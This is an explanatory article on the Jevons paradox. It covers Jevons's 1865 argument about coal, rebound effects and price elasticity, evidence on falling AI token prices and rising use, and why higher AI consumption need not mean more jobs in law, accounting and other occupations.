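# Jevons paradox and labour demand: when efficiency raises consumption, and when it raises employment

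## Jevons's argument about coal and how it came to be applied to AI and jobs

The Jevons paradox occurs when people learn to use a resource more efficiently and end up consuming more of it in total. It is named after the English economist William Stanley Jevons, who argued in *The Coal Question* (1865) that better steam engines and furnaces would raise Britain's coal consumption and make coal expensive sooner. NPR's *Why the AI world is suddenly obsessed with a 160-year-old economics paradox* (2025) recounts that economists mostly forgot the argument in the twentieth century, until the oil crisis of the 1970s made them ask how much fuel a more efficient car would really save. Since the beginning of 2025, executives, investors and economists have applied it to artificial intelligence, some to predict how much AI people will consume and others to predict how many people will have work.

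Satya Nadella, the chief executive of Microsoft, applied the Jevons paradox to the consumption of AI in January 2025. The Chinese company DeepSeek had released R1 that month, a model it described as equal to OpenAI's o1 and had reportedly built for a fraction of the cost. Technology shares fell around the world on fears that American firms were losing their lead (Fortune, 2025). On 27 January Nadella wrote on LinkedIn that the Jevons paradox had struck again, and that the use of AI would "skyrocket" as it became more efficient and accessible. He repeated the argument to investors on an earnings call two days later (Microsoft, 2025). He said that each generation of hardware typically more than doubled the performance per dollar of running a model, and that better software brought a more than tenfold gain with each generation of models. Demand would grow "exponentially" in response, so Microsoft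 would keep adding computing capacity. He has been right about quantity so far, since Google processes 330 times as many tokens (the fragments of text that language models read and write) as two years ago, although prices have fallen almost as fast, according to *Jevons Paradox in AI* (Dubach, 2026).

Torsten Slok, chief economist of the investment firm Apollo, applied the argument to work in a note published on 28 April (Apollo, 2026). He argued that AI tools would lower the cost of some tasks done by lawyers, accountants and consultants, and that cheaper services would attract more buyers, increasing the number of firms and workers in these professions. He called this the "Jevons employment effect" and predicted without qualification that AI will increase both productivity and employment. In *A 160-year-old paradox explains why AI will create more lawyers and accountants*, Angelo (2026)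 observed that labour plays the role of coal in this version of the analogy.

Aaron Levie, the chief executive of the software company Box, had taken a position between the two in December 2025. He predicted that most AI tokens would be used for work that nobody does today, such as software projects nobody would have started and contracts nobody would have reviewed (quoted in Willison, 2025). This forecast concerns the amount of work that gets done and leaves open whether people or software will do it.

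Nadella's claim can easily be true when Slok's is false. Suppose that a law firm's clients order three times as many contracts once AI has made them cheap. The firm uses more AI, so the Jevons paradox holds for AI and Nadella is right. But the firm's need for lawyers also depends on how many hours a lawyer still spends on each contract. If those hours fall to a fifth of what they were, the firm needs only three-fifths as much of its lawyers' time as before, and Slok is wrong about that firm.

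### The chapter "Of the Economy of Fuel"

Jevons made the argument in one chapter, "Of the Economy of Fuel" (chapter 6 in the first edition, chapter 7 in the second edition of 1866). He was answering people who accepted that Britain's coal was finite but thought the country could grow without using more of it if engineers could get several times as much work out of each ton.

Jevons accepted that much coal was wasted. A good engine of the 1860s got no more than about a sixth of the possible work out of its coal, and an open grate in a house sent at least four-fifths of its heat up the chimney. But he called it "wholly a confusion of ideas" to suppose that using coal economically meant using less of it. He held that "the very contrary" was true, and that economical use increased consumption.

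Jevons confined this argument to industry, first setting aside the coal that households burned. They used about a ton per person each year, roughly a third of the national total, and he thought they could cut this down with some loss of comfort and a change of habits. Most of the coal they saved would stay in the ground for later generations. Part of this saving would come from giving up "the enjoyment of a good fire" rather than from using a more efficient grate, so the passage only partly supports reading him as an early source for the idea that the paradox fails where people already have as much of a thing as they want.

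For industry he began with a piece of arithmetic. The coal that a trade burns equals the number of works in the trade multiplied by the average amount that each of them burns. An efficiency gain lowers the second number. Whether total consumption falls depends on what happens to the first, and Jevons traced this through the case of a blast furnace, which smelts iron ore into pig iron:

1. The furnace needs less coal for each ton of iron.
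2. Ironmasters' costs fall, and their profits rise.
3. The profits attract new capital into the trade.
4. The price of pig iron falls.
5. Buyers want more of it.
6. In the end the trade has so many more furnaces that they "more than make up for the diminished consumption of each."

Each step depends on conditions beyond the saving of coal. If a few firms could keep newcomers out, the sequence might stop at the second step, with high profits and no fall in price. It would stop at the fourth if buyers already had about as much iron as they could use. Jevons knew that the sequence would not always finish, and his next sentence covers such cases. Where one branch of industry does not burn more coal after an efficiency gain, its progress still "excites a new activity in most other branches", and these burn the coal. He had an example from the iron trade. In the eighteenth century, the ironworks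 at Coalbrookdale in Shropshire used a water-wheel to power the blast for its furnaces. Water was scarce, so the owners installed a steam engine to pump it back to the upper pond, and burning coal in the engine made it possible to use coal in the furnaces.

The fallback makes the argument much more plausible for the economy as a whole, but much harder to test, because a rise in coal consumption anywhere can then count as evidence for it.

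### His evidence from engines and iron

Jevons told the history of the steam engine as a history of saving fuel. Thomas Savery's early engine lost so much heat that hardly anyone could afford to run it, and in Jevons's words "it consumed no coal, because its rate of consumption was too high." The engineer James Brindley inspected one of Thomas Newcomen's later engines at Wolverhampton and concluded that it could not spread unless it burned less coal, since horses, wind and air were cheaper sources of power. John Smeaton then nearly doubled the efficiency of this type of engine, and James Watt more than doubled it again. In this account, greater efficiency can make a machine worth using where nobody used it before, as well as making existing uses cheaper.

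To show how much engines had improved, Jevons printed a table of their "duty", the number of pounds of water an engine could raise one foot for each bushel (84 pounds) of coal.

| Date | Engine | Duty (million lb) |
|---|---|---|
| 1769 | Average of the old atmospheric engines | 5.59 |
| 1772 | Smeaton's engine | 9.45 |
| 1776 | Watt's improved engine | 21.6 |
| 1830 | Average of Cornish engines | 43.35 |
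| 1850s | Average of Cornish engines | 54 |
| 1850s | Best engine | 80 |

The gain from the first row to the last is a little over fourteenfold, and the first edition describes it as "ten or fifteen-fold". In the second edition, which dates the last two rows to 1859, Jevons noted that their figures might refer to 112 pounds of coal rather than 84. If so, the best engine did about 60 million per 84 pounds, and the gain is just under elevenfold. He changed his text to "at least ten-fold", which is correct in either case. The table shows that engines became more efficient, but not that they burned more coal overall. For that, Jevons relied on the drained mines, town water supplies and factories that everyone could see.

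His figures for Scottish iron, from a later chapter of the first edition of *The Coal Question*, are better evidence because they cover both the coal needed per ton of iron and the amount of iron made. When ironmasters began to blow heated air into their furnaces instead of cold, the coal needed for a ton of cast iron fell from seven tons to between two and two and a half. Scotland made 37,500 tons of pig iron in 1830 and 1,160,000 tons in 1863. At seven tons of coal per ton of iron, its furnaces burned 262,500 tons of coal in 1830. At two tons, they burned 2,320,000 in 1863.

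Jevons called this a tenfold increase in coal use. On his own numbers it is nearer ninefold, or about elevenfold if each ton of iron took two and a half tons of coal, so "tenfold" is a fair round figure. He did not stress how much output had to grow for coal use to rise at all. Because coal per ton of iron fell to two-sevenths of its earlier level, output had to exceed three and a half times its 1830 level before the furnaces burned more coal than they had that year. It reached thirty-one times that level. A similar outcome in another trade, or for another resource, would also depend on output growing by more than the efficiency gain.

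It is unclear how much of that growth came from saving coal. Scottish output was already rising before the hot blast, from 20,000 tons in 1820 to 37,500 in 1830. Had it kept up that pace until 1863 with no saving of coal, Scotland would have made about 300,000 tons of iron and burned about 2.1 million tons of coal, not far below the 2.3 million that Jevons calculated. A single decade is a poor basis for a trend, and expensive iron might well have slowed the growth, so this comparison proves little by itself, but it does show the weakness of comparing one year with another. Britain was building railways, ships and factories in these decades, so demand for iron would have risen anyway. Jevons's figures show that a more efficient trade does not necessarily burn less coal, but they do not establish that efficiency was the main reason this one burned more.

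Jevons expected the same pattern to continue. A cheaper engine would make nearly profitable uses worthwhile. He named pumping sewage out of towns and spreading it on farmland, ploughing by steam, and ocean shipping. He wrote that coal saved by an inventor is "only saved from one use to be employed in others". He inferred that Britain could not keep up its rate of growth. If consumption kept multiplying at the same rate, in rather more than a century the average mine would be 4,000 feet deep and coal would cost much more than the most expensive coal of his day. He foresaw a ruinous rise in price long before the coal ran out, though NPR summarises this as a prediction that England would run out of coal.

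Jevons's forecast failed, largely because other sources of energy replaced coal, a possibility he had considered and dismissed. John Maynard Keynes wrote in 1936 that the argument about coal was "over-strained and exaggerated". Clark and Foster (2001) quote this verdict in *William Stanley Jevons and The Coal Question* and largely agree with it, but they single out the chapter on fuel as the part that later readers still value. That seems right, since the failed forecast is evidence against his view of substitutes but not against his reasoning about efficiency.

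### Jevons took the principle from labour

Jevons himself used employment to support his argument about coal, though people who apply the paradox to jobs usually present this as an extension of an idea about fuel. Immediately after declaring in the chapter that economy in using fuel raises consumption, he appealed to "a principle recognised in many parallel instances", and his first instance was employment. He wrote that new machinery saves labour and puts people out of work "for the moment", but also makes products cheaper, which increases demand so much that "eventually the sphere of employment is greatly widened." Often, he added, the workers whose labour is saved are more in demand than before. He then mentioned seamstresses, writing that the sewing machine had "perhaps in no case" injured them and that they had often earned wages nobody had thought possible.

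Jevons gives two further examples. A cut in taxes or tolls tends to increase the gross revenue from them and sometimes the net revenue too, and a merchant may earn more from a large business at a low rate of profit than from a small one at a high rate. He then turns to coal, where he argues that the same principles apply "with even greater force and distinctness" because nearly every industry uses it.

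Slok's application of the paradox to labour has more precedent in Jevons than its critics may suppose, though Jevons supports it less than the borrowed name suggests. Jevons assumed that his readers would already accept the claim about labour, and used it to make the claim about coal believable. Citing the coal argument as grounds for the claim about labour is therefore circular. Economists had also been disputing for decades whether machinery creates as much work as it destroys. Jevons's one example, the sewing machine, is mostly about wages and includes no figures, not even the number of seamstresses before and after the machine was introduced. He also hedged it with "perhaps" and "often".

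A few pages later, Jevons's argument points in the opposite direction. He was considering the air-engine, a rival to the steam engine that promised to do the same work with half the coal or less. If inventors perfected it, he wrote, every branch of manufacture would receive a fresh impulse and "hand labour will be still further replaced by mechanical labour". In that sentence, using coal more efficiently leads to more coal use and fewer workers in any given operation. In the preceding chapter, on British invention, he had described machine tools as "the substitution of iron hands for human hands" and quoted the engineer William Fairbairn on the change in Manchester. When Fairbairn first came to the city, workmen built all machinery by hand, with no planing or shaping machines and only very imperfect lathes. By 1861, he said, machine tools did everything, and more accurately.

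The book gives figures for one steam-driven coal ship, which made 57 voyages to London in a year and delivered 62,842 tons with a crew of 21. Carrying the same coal under sail would have taken sixteen ships and 144 men, 123 more than the steamer needed. Each sailor on the steamer therefore moved nearly seven times as much coal, and the trade would have had to carry nearly seven times the tonnage before steam employed as many seamen as sail. Jevons used these figures to praise the economy of steam and did not discuss what happened to the seamen who were no longer needed.

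Jevons's remarks on machines and labour are consistent if he meant that machines displace people from particular operations while growing demand draws people, sometimes the same people, into a larger industry. But readers can take either of two lessons about AI from them. If AI corresponds to coal, cheaper AI will lead to much greater use of AI, some of it to replace people. If human work corresponds to coal, demand for workers will rise as AI makes them more efficient. Jevons wrote sentences that support each lesson, and which one applies to a given occupation depends on facts about demand and technology that he had no exact terms for.

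### Elasticity, and two kinds of technology

He lacked the term *price elasticity* of demand, which is the percentage by which the quantity people buy rises for each 1 per cent fall in the price. (Strictly the number is negative, because price and quantity move in opposite directions, but it is simpler to drop the minus sign.) Suppose a firm sells 100 contract reviews a month at $100 each, then cuts the price by 10 per cent, to $90. If the elasticity is 0.5, sales rise by 5 per cent, to 105, and revenue falls from $10,000 to $9,450. If the elasticity is 1.5, sales rise by 15 per cent, to 115, and revenue rises to $10,350. Economists call demand *inelastic* when the elasticity is below 1 and *elastic* when it is above 1.

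The same dividing line matters for a resource, such as a lawyer's time. If the price fell because each review now takes 10 per cent less of that time, 105 reviews need fewer hours in total than the original 100 did, while 115 need more. The dividing line is the same only in the simplest case, where labour is the whole cost and the customer gets the whole saving. Later sections cover other cases. People nearly always buy more of a thing when it becomes cheaper, but in every case total use of the resource rises only if they buy enough more to outweigh the saving on each unit.

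*Labour-augmenting technology* lets workers produce more per hour at a job they still do, while *automation* transfers a task from people to a machine or to software. The sewing machine of the 1860s augmented labour, since a seamstress had to sit at it and guide the cloth. An AI model that drafts a contract for a lawyer to correct may also be augmenting labour, but if a client gets a usable contract from the same model without a lawyer, the model has automated the task. A product can move from one category to the other as it improves, or serve as both at once for different customers.

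Labour differs from coal in that a task can be automated until it needs no human labour at all, whereas even a perfect engine needs some fuel. Jevons reported that an ordinary steam engine burned about 4 pounds of coal per horse-power each hour. An engine improved as far as was probable would burn 2.5 pounds, and a theoretically perfect one, working at the usual temperatures, 1.86. An air-engine might burn less, but even a perfect one would burn some coal. Because a given amount of work always requires a minimum amount of coal, enough growth in work must eventually increase coal use. Human labour in a task has no such minimum. Augmentation reduces the hours needed per unit but leaves them above zero, so a large enough rise in demand can bring back all the hours saved. Once a task is fully automated, no rise in demand for it creates any human work in it.

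### Brynjolfsson's conditions

Erik Brynjolfsson, an economist at Stanford University, applied the paradox to occupations before Slok did, at the annual meeting of American economists in January 2025, shortly before Nadella's post. He was more careful than Slok, saying that AI could increase the demand for workers in *some* occupations. NPR, reporting his argument, listed three conditions that an occupation must meet.

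For the Jevons effect to raise employment, AI must first make workers more productive. It may fail to do so because it hardly changes what a worker produces in an hour, or because it is so good that the occupation no longer needs people. The higher productivity must then lead to lower prices. This does not require lower pay, because a worker who produces more per hour can earn the same wage while each unit costs less. Finally, demand must be elastic, meaning that customers respond strongly enough to the lower prices.

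These are the steps in Jevons's blast-furnace sequence, with labour in place of coal. His first step corresponds to the gain in productivity. The entry of new capital and the fall in the price of iron correspond to the second condition, and the rush of buyers to the third. The only addition is the possibility that the technology makes the worker unnecessary. Jevons had no reason to consider this for fuel, because no improvement to a coal furnace could have made coal unnecessary.

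Brynjolfsson gave a historical example of each outcome. Jet aircraft made pilots far more productive by letting them fly farther and faster, which lowered the cost per mile. People then flew so much more that demand for pilots rose. Farming's productivity gains were at least as impressive, and food prices fell, but people did not eat much more, and agriculture's share of American workers dropped from 40 per cent in about 1900 to less than 2 per cent today. Both cases meet the first two conditions, but only air travel meets the third.

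These examples illustrate the argument well but are weak tests of it. Over the same decades people became richer and could spend more on air travel, and as long as every jet needed a cockpit crew, the number of flights set a minimum for the number of pilots. Brynjolfsson also suggested that something like the Jevons process might already be happening to coders, translators and radiologists, because AI seemed to be raising their productivity while their numbers grew. That was an impression from the start of 2025, and growth in an occupation that uses AI does not by itself show that AI caused the growth.

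Slok's note does little to show that these conditions hold. He argues that AI will make professional services cheaper and that "when things get cheaper, demand goes up." That is as true of bread as of legal advice, and it doesn't establish that demand is elastic. He offers no estimate of elasticity for any of the professions he names. Of his three charts, the one that shows employment expanding is labelled "Illustration" and contains no data. The other two show falling unemployment among young workers and a record number of new businesses. Slok links the two by arguing that recent graduates are founding companies and competing with established firms. Angelo objects that this is evidence of entrepreneurship, not of law firms or accountants hiring more people. He adds that an industry can grow while the people who used to work in it lose out.

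Angelo's other objection goes back to the earliest part of Jevons's history, when steam power met an enormous unserved demand. Nobody could afford to drain the flooded mines, so any engine cheap enough to run could be put to use at once. There may be as many contracts that nobody drafts and accounts that nobody examines because the work costs too much. Or lawyers and accountants may already supply most of what their clients want, in which case AI will let fewer people do the same work.

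## How much of an efficiency gain is lost to extra use

The *rebound effect* is the share of the expected saving from an efficiency gain that is lost to extra use. Suppose a driver burns 1,000 litres of fuel a year and buys a car that needs half as much per kilometre. The expected saving is 500 litres. If the driver then travels further and saves only 400 litres, the rebound is 20 per cent. At 100 per cent, the new car saves no fuel. Above 100 per cent, the driver burns more fuel than before, which is the Jevons paradox, also called *backfire* by energy economists.

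### From elasticity to rebound

In the simplest case, fuel is the only cost of driving and its price at the pump does not change. A 1 per cent gain in efficiency then makes each kilometre about 1 per cent cheaper. If the price elasticity of demand for driving is *e*, people drive about *e* per cent further, while each kilometre takes about 1 per cent less fuel. Putting the two together:

change in fuel use = (*e* − 1) per cent

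If people did not respond to a 1 per cent efficiency gain, fuel use would fall by 1 per cent, so for a small gain the rebound equals the elasticity. An elasticity of 0.2 means a rebound of 20 per cent.

Larger gains compound. If efficiency rises by a factor *g* and the elasticity stays constant, distance grows by a factor of *g*^*e* and fuel use changes by a factor of *g*^(*e* − 1). The rebound is then (*g*^*e* − 1)/(*g* − 1). For a doubling of efficiency, which would halve fuel use if nobody drove any further, the results are:

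| Elasticity | Distance driven | Fuel use | Rebound |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | +15% | −43% | 15% |
| 0.5 | +41% | −29% | 41% |
| 1 | +100% | no change | 100% |
| 1.5 | +183% | +41% | 183% |

Driving has costs besides fuel, which weaken the effect. Suppose a kilometre costs 40 cents, including wear on the car and the driver's time, of which fuel is 10 cents. Doubling the car's efficiency saves 5 cents, so the full cost falls by only an eighth. Even with an elasticity of 1.5, the driver then travels 22 per cent further and burns 39 per cent less fuel, whereas the simple formula gives 41 per cent more. For a 1 per cent gain in efficiency, fuel use changes by about (*s* × *e* − 1) per cent, where *s* is the share of fuel in the full cost. Backfire requires an elasticity above 1/*s*, which is 4 in this example. It is therefore most likely where fuel is a large part of the cost, as in the iron-smelting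 that Jevons wrote about. If the efficient machine also costs more to buy, the rebound is smaller still.

### Indirect and economy-wide rebound

All of this is *direct* rebound, the extra use of the service that has become cheaper. A driver with an elasticity of 0.2 also spends less on fuel and may use the savings to buy a flight or a sofa, which take energy to provide. This is *indirect* rebound. The two partly offset each other, because extra driving uses up some of the savings. If the elasticity is 1 and fuel is the only cost of driving, the fuel bill stays the same and leaves no savings to spend elsewhere. If the elasticity is above 1, the fuel bill rises and the driver has to cut back on other things.

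Further effects appear only when many people and firms use energy more efficiently. Their lower demand may reduce the price of fuel, so others buy more. Energy-intensive goods get cheaper and their producers expand. Lower costs may also speed up economic growth, which raises demand for energy of every kind. *Economy-wide* rebound usually means the sum of these effects and the direct and indirect ones.

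In the 1980s the economists Daniel Khazzoom and Leonard Brookes separately argued that the total could be large. Khazzoom objected that forecasts of the savings from efficiency standards for household appliances ignored how users would respond. Brookes made a broader claim about national energy use. Saunders (1992), in *The Khazzoom-Brookes Postulate and Neoclassical Growth*, gave their idea a formal basis and named it the *Khazzoom–Brookes postulate*. It states that efficiency improvements that pay for themselves raise energy consumption in the economy as a whole.

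Saunders used the standard theory of growth, in which an economy produces its output from capital, labour and energy. The result depends on the *elasticity of substitution* (σ), which here measures how readily firms use energy in place of other inputs when energy becomes relatively cheaper. A 1 per cent gain in efficiency makes useful energy (heat, motion, light) 1 per cent cheaper, so firms use about σ per cent more of it for each unit of output, but they need 1 per cent less fuel to get a given amount of it. Fuel use therefore changes by (σ − 1) per cent, plus any growth in output that the gain brings. The formula has the same form as the one for driving, with substitution between inputs in place of the driver's demand for kilometres.

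If σ is 1, fuel per unit of output does not change, so any growth in output raises total fuel use. With energy at 5 per cent of costs, and with the amounts of capital and labour and the price of fuel fixed, a 1 per cent efficiency gain raises output and fuel use by about 0.05 per cent, a rebound of 105 per cent. If σ is instead 0.5, fuel use falls by about 0.47 per cent, a rebound of 53 per cent. The postulate is therefore true in some versions of the theory and false in others. *The Energy Rebound Battle*, in Issues in Science and Technology, recounts that Saunders tried different assumptions about substitution and found that the usefulness of efficiency for saving energy depended entirely on them. He wrote that he was "by no means proving" the postulate, only making it harder to dismiss.

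Critics objected that Saunders had treated energy itself as an input, when firms want the service it provides. Saunders (2000), in *Does Predicted Rebound Depend on Distinguishing Between Energy and Energy Services?*, replied that his results were the same when he added a separate sector for energy services. He also stressed that gains in the efficiency of labour and capital raise energy use, which makes the postulate harder to test. When these gains happen alongside gains in energy efficiency, total energy use can grow even if better engines and boilers are saving energy.

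### Estimates for cars, homes and lighting

Direct rebound is the easiest kind to measure. Small and Van Dender's *Fuel Efficiency and Motor Vehicle Travel* (2007) uses data on American states from 1966 to 2001 to estimate how driving responds to the fuel cost per mile. It puts the rebound at 4.5 per cent in the short run and 22 per cent in the long run. The rebound fell as incomes rose, and the long-run figure was about 11 per cent at the incomes and fuel prices of 1997 to 2001. Much of the variation in the data comes from petrol prices, and drivers may react less to a more efficient engine than to a price they see at every filling station.

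Field trials measure behaviour more directly. Davis (2008), in *Durable Goods and Residential Demand for Energy and Water*, studied a trial in a small Kansas town whose residents received efficient washing machines. The residents washed 5.6 per cent more clothes, a small increase compared with the energy and water the machines saved. Cheaper washing does not give people many more clothes to wash, and loading a machine still takes time.

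Estimates of the rebound for home heating and cooling in rich countries mostly range from about 5 to 40 per cent, but they are much higher where people previously had too little heating or cooling. In some poor British households, the rebound from better heating was close to 100 per cent because residents warmed rooms they had previously left cold, whereas richer households already kept their homes as warm as they liked.

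Mexico saw a clear case of backfire when its government paid households to replace old refrigerators and air conditioners. *Cash for Coolers* (Davis, Fuchs and Gertler, 2014) compared the electricity bills of households that took part with those of households that did not. New refrigerators cut electricity use by 8 per cent, about a quarter of the predicted saving, while new air conditioners increased it. Extra use explains only part of the refrigerators' shortfall, because the new models were often larger and had features the old ones lacked. It is often hard to separate these two effects, because people tend to buy more capable machines when they buy more efficient ones.

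Lighting shows how much the elasticity of demand for one service can change. In *The Long Run Demand for Lighting*, Fouquet and Pearson (2012) traced the price and use of artificial light in Britain over three centuries. They estimated that the price elasticity reached about 1.7 in the nineteenth century, when most homes were dark after sunset, and had fallen to about 0.5 by the end of the twentieth. If the price of light fell in proportion, the same improvement in lamp efficiency would have raised energy use in the earlier period and cut it in the later one. British street lighting is a more ambiguous example. Between 1920 and 1995, lamps became about twenty times as efficient, yet street lighting used about thirty times as much electricity, while the length of road grew by only half. The country also became richer and traffic grew, so better lamps were not the only reason for brighter streets.

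### Why economy-wide estimates are disputed

For single services, rebound is usually well below 100 per cent, and the exceptions tend to involve people who previously had much less of the service than they wanted. Including indirect effects raises the figures. In a statistical analysis of 1,118 estimates from 43 studies of households, the average was roughly 41 to 52 per cent.

Estimates for whole economies are higher still. As part of an assessment covering more than 500 studies and reports, the UK Energy Research Centre published a technical report on the Khazzoom–Brookes postulate and judged the evidence for it suggestive but not conclusive. Eight of the studies it covered used computable general equilibrium models, which represent an economy's industries and households as a system of equations. Researchers solve the equations with and without an efficiency gain and compare energy use.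 All eight produced rebounds above 37 per cent, and some were above 100. In a later review, *Energy efficiency and economy-wide rebound effects* (2021), Brockway, Sorrell and colleagues concluded that rebound may cancel more than half of the expected savings.

In *Estimating the economy-wide rebound effect using empirically identified structural vector autoregressions*, Bruns, Moneta and Stern (2021) used monthly and quarterly American data on energy use, energy prices and output instead of modelling every industry. They statistically isolated the changes in energy use that prices and output did not explain, and treated these as changes in efficiency. They estimated that the rebound was around 100 per cent after four years, which would mean that efficiency gains had saved almost no energy.

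It is hard to know how much weight to give any of these results. The equilibrium models depend heavily on the elasticities of substitution that their builders choose, as Saunders's own results did. The statistical approach treats unexplained changes as efficiency gains, although an economy that shifts from steel-making to banking also needs less energy for its output. And nobody can observe the same economy without its efficiency gains. Economy-wide backfire may well have occurred in periods of rapid industrial growth, but the evidence does not show that it is the normal outcome.

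### The price and volume of AI tokens

AI computing is a current example, with far larger efficiency gains than cars or washing machines. Tokens are like the kilometres in the driving example, and chips and electricity are like the fuel. Rapid growth in tokens is therefore a Jevons paradox only if the total use of chips and electricity to produce them grows too.

How fast AI prices have fallen depends on which price is measured. *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology* (Roodman and Bye, 2026) tracks the lowest cost of reaching a given score on five benchmarks of mathematics, science and games. *The Price of Progress* (Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues, 2025) also holds the score constant, but covers a shorter period and includes software engineering benchmarks. It separately tracks the cost of running the best models. *The Price of Intelligence* (Zhu, 2026) builds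 an index of list prices per token across the whole range of models, adjusted for their capability. *The Emerging Market for Intelligence* (Demirer, Fradkin and colleagues, 2025) calculates what customers actually paid on OpenRouter, a marketplace where software developers buy access to hundreds of models.

| Source | What it prices | Period | Change per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Roodman and Bye | Cheapest way to reach a fixed score | Since 2023 | 13-fold fall |
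| Gundlach and colleagues | Running a benchmark at a fixed score | April 2024 to November 2025 | 5- to 10-fold fall |
| Zhu | List price per token, adjusted for capability | January 2025 to July 2026 | 40% fall |
| Demirer and colleagues | Average price paid per token | 2025 | Roughly flat |
| Gundlach and colleagues | Running the best available models | April 2024 to November 2025 | 3- to 18-fold rise |

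In one of Roodman and Bye's examples, an OpenAI reasoning model released in January 2025 could score 75 per cent on an exam of PhD-level science questions for about 30 cents a question. Less than eighteen months later, GPT-5.6 Luna did so for 0.04 cents a question. The price of reaching a given score falls fastest just after a model first reaches it, at 66 per cent a quarter, and the decline slows to about 32 per cent a quarter two years later.

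Zhu's rate is much lower because the index covers all the models on sale, not just the cheapest at each level. The rate is also uncertain, with a 95 per cent interval of about 10 to 59 per cent a year, and the index did not fall in the first seven months of 2026. Zhu could not establish any fall in the price of a completed task, but the data on tokens per task were too limited to contradict Roodman and Bye, because they came from a single measurement in the summer of 2026 and covered few of the cheapest models.

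A simpler explanation for the flat average price is that customers bought better models as the price of a given capability fell. Demirer and colleagues found that the price of a model as capable as GPT-4 fell about a thousandfold in two years, but that new models often launched at the same price as the ones they replaced. Over 2025, the capability score of the model behind the median token on OpenRouter rose from 0.30 to 0.44.

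Use has grown very fast on every available count. Dubach reports that the number of tokens passing through Google's interfaces for outside developers rose 4.6-fold in the year to the third quarter of 2026, and that OpenRouter's weekly volume grew about 27-fold a year over twenty months. OpenRouter's growth came partly from customers moving there from elsewhere. Peterson (2026), in *Is the business of frontier AI companies selling tokens?*, cites a cleaner comparison, limited to firms that already had ChatGPT Enterprise in June 2025. The number of tokens the models wrote for those firms roughly quadrupled by March 2026. But the firms paid by subscription, so the increase is weak evidence of how they would respond to a lower price per token.

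### Is demand for tokens elastic?

Dubach finds that token prices are falling and volumes growing at similar speeds, which is what an elasticity of 1 would produce. A tenfold price cut would then lead buyers to use ten times as many tokens for the same money. His example is a bank with $2 million approved for AI contract review. After the price cut, the bank reviews ten times as many contracts, but its spending stays flat because its head of operations would struggle to persuade the finance department that a cheaper product deserves a larger budget. Dubach grants that the similar speeds prove nothing by themselves, because Google does not sell its tokens at the fixed-capability prices in the comparison.

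For a direct estimate he turns to Demirer and colleagues, who report short-run elasticities "just above one". Several companies often host the same open-weight model at different prices. The researchers used 32,539 daily observations of such hosts on OpenRouter to estimate how a host's volume varied with its price, which is a narrower measure than the demand for AI. Comparing hosts and models on the same date gave an elasticity of 0.55, which is misleading because better models cost more and also attract more use. Comparing only hosts of the same model raised it to 1.08. Their preferred estimate, which also removes lasting differences between hosts and anything that affects a model on a particular day, is 1.11 with a standard error of 0.22, so the true value could plausibly be anywhere from about 0.7 to 1.5.

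When one host cuts its price, part of its new business comes from other hosts of the same model. If all of them cut their prices together, none could gain customers this way, so demand across the market must respond less than demand for one host. Demirer and colleagues conclude that in the short run the market's response is too weak for a Jevons paradox. OpenRouter's software also often chooses the host for the customer, partly on price, so some of the measured response is automatic. *Tokens Aren't Fungible* estimates an elasticity of "almost exactly one", but it also uses OpenRouter data, so it provides only weak independent support. The estimate Dubach cites does not show that demand across the market has an elasticity of 1, though his bank may be typical.

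Demirer and colleagues leave open how use responds to price over the longer run. A firm may take a year to decide what to do with a cheaper model, and that decision can't be inferred from day-to-day price changes. Dubach notes that cheaper tokens also change what developers build, since a program that calls a model hundreds of times for each task makes sense only when calls cost very little.

*Efficiency Will Not Lead to Sustainable Reasoning AI* (2025) goes further, arguing that demand for computing has no natural limit because a reasoning model can always use more of it to improve an answer. But a buyer can want more at every price and still keep to a fixed budget, like the bank. On OpenRouter, most tokens in 2025 came from models well below the best available, and people doing translation paid for much less capability than programmers did. Many uses seem to reach a point where a better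 answer is not worth the extra cost.

Total spending on AI has risen. In Peterson's figures, Anthropic's annualised revenue grew from over $5 billion in August 2025 to over $47 billion in May 2026. An elasticity measures the effect of a price change when nothing else changes, and over those months the models also became able to do work that earlier ones could not do at any price. Such growth is compatible with a long-run elasticity above 1, but it is no better proof of one than Jevons's comparison of Scottish iron in 1830 and 1863.

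### Cheaper tokens and more efficient chips

Token prices can also fall without a gain in efficiency. Gundlach and colleagues tried to separate the causes by looking at open-weight models, which sell at thin margins because any company can host them, and then removing the effect of falling hardware prices. This left a gain of about threefold a year from better algorithms. The rest of the fall in prices came from cheaper hardware and competition.

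If a company cuts its prices only by accepting a lower margin, each token takes as much computing as before, so any increase in use raises total consumption of chips and electricity, however low the elasticity. If it makes its models more efficient and keeps the money saved as profit, customers have no reason to use more, and the full saving in computing remains. The formula for rebound applies only when efficiency improves and the price falls with it. Some AI prices may also be below cost. According to Peterson, Anthropic had an operating loss of more than $8 billion in 2025 on revenue of nearly $4.6 billion, though much of its spending went on developing new models.

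Figures on energy itself are scarcer. *The environmental impact of ICT in the era of data* (2026) quotes Google as reporting that the energy used by the median text prompt in its Gemini apps fell 33-fold in the year to May 2025. Google's 330-fold growth in tokens from May 2024 to May 2026 included 6.7-fold growth in the second year, which implies about 49-fold growth in the first. If energy per token had fallen as fast as energy per median prompt, Google would have used about one and a half times as much energy to run its models at the end of that first year as at the start, a slight backfire. But prompts and tokens are different units, and the median does not reflect the long reasoning tasks that use the most energy. A modest change in either figure could turn the increase into a saving.

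## Why higher consumption does not by itself mean more jobs

Whether more efficient AI increases the total use of chips and electricity is a separate question from whether it increases employment. The analogy with coal tends to conflate four things, any of which can rise while another falls: the use of AI, the output of a sector, employment in that sector, and how well its existing workers fare.

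### Four quantities in one analogy

Some recent versions of the argument are only about how much AI is used. *Judgement in the Age of Jev* (2026) proposes a "Jevons hypothesis for machine evaluation", which predicts that organisations will have AI models check and score far more work once this becomes cheap and fast. The prediction applies only if an organisation has a large unmet demand for evaluation and the costs of integrating the models and reviewing their results do not outweigh the saving. The paper also warns against treating the analogy as a law. Even if the hypothesis is right, it does not predict how many people will evaluate work for a living.

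Chang (2026), in *AI, Legal Labor, and the Jevons Paradox*, argues that as legal services become cheaper, AI will expand legal work, create new categories of labour and restructure the profession without shrinking it. But "legal work" can mean either the documents and advice that clients receive or the hours that lawyers put in. Clients could receive more documents and advice even if lawyers worked fewer hours in total.

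*The Directions of Technical Change* (2026) applies the term "Jevons paradox" to another quantity, the share of the working day that a person spends on a task. In its model, people who become more skilled at a task spend more time on it if the tasks in their job can substitute for one another, and less if the job requires a set amount of each. A lawyer might therefore spend more of the week on research even as the firm employs fewer lawyers.

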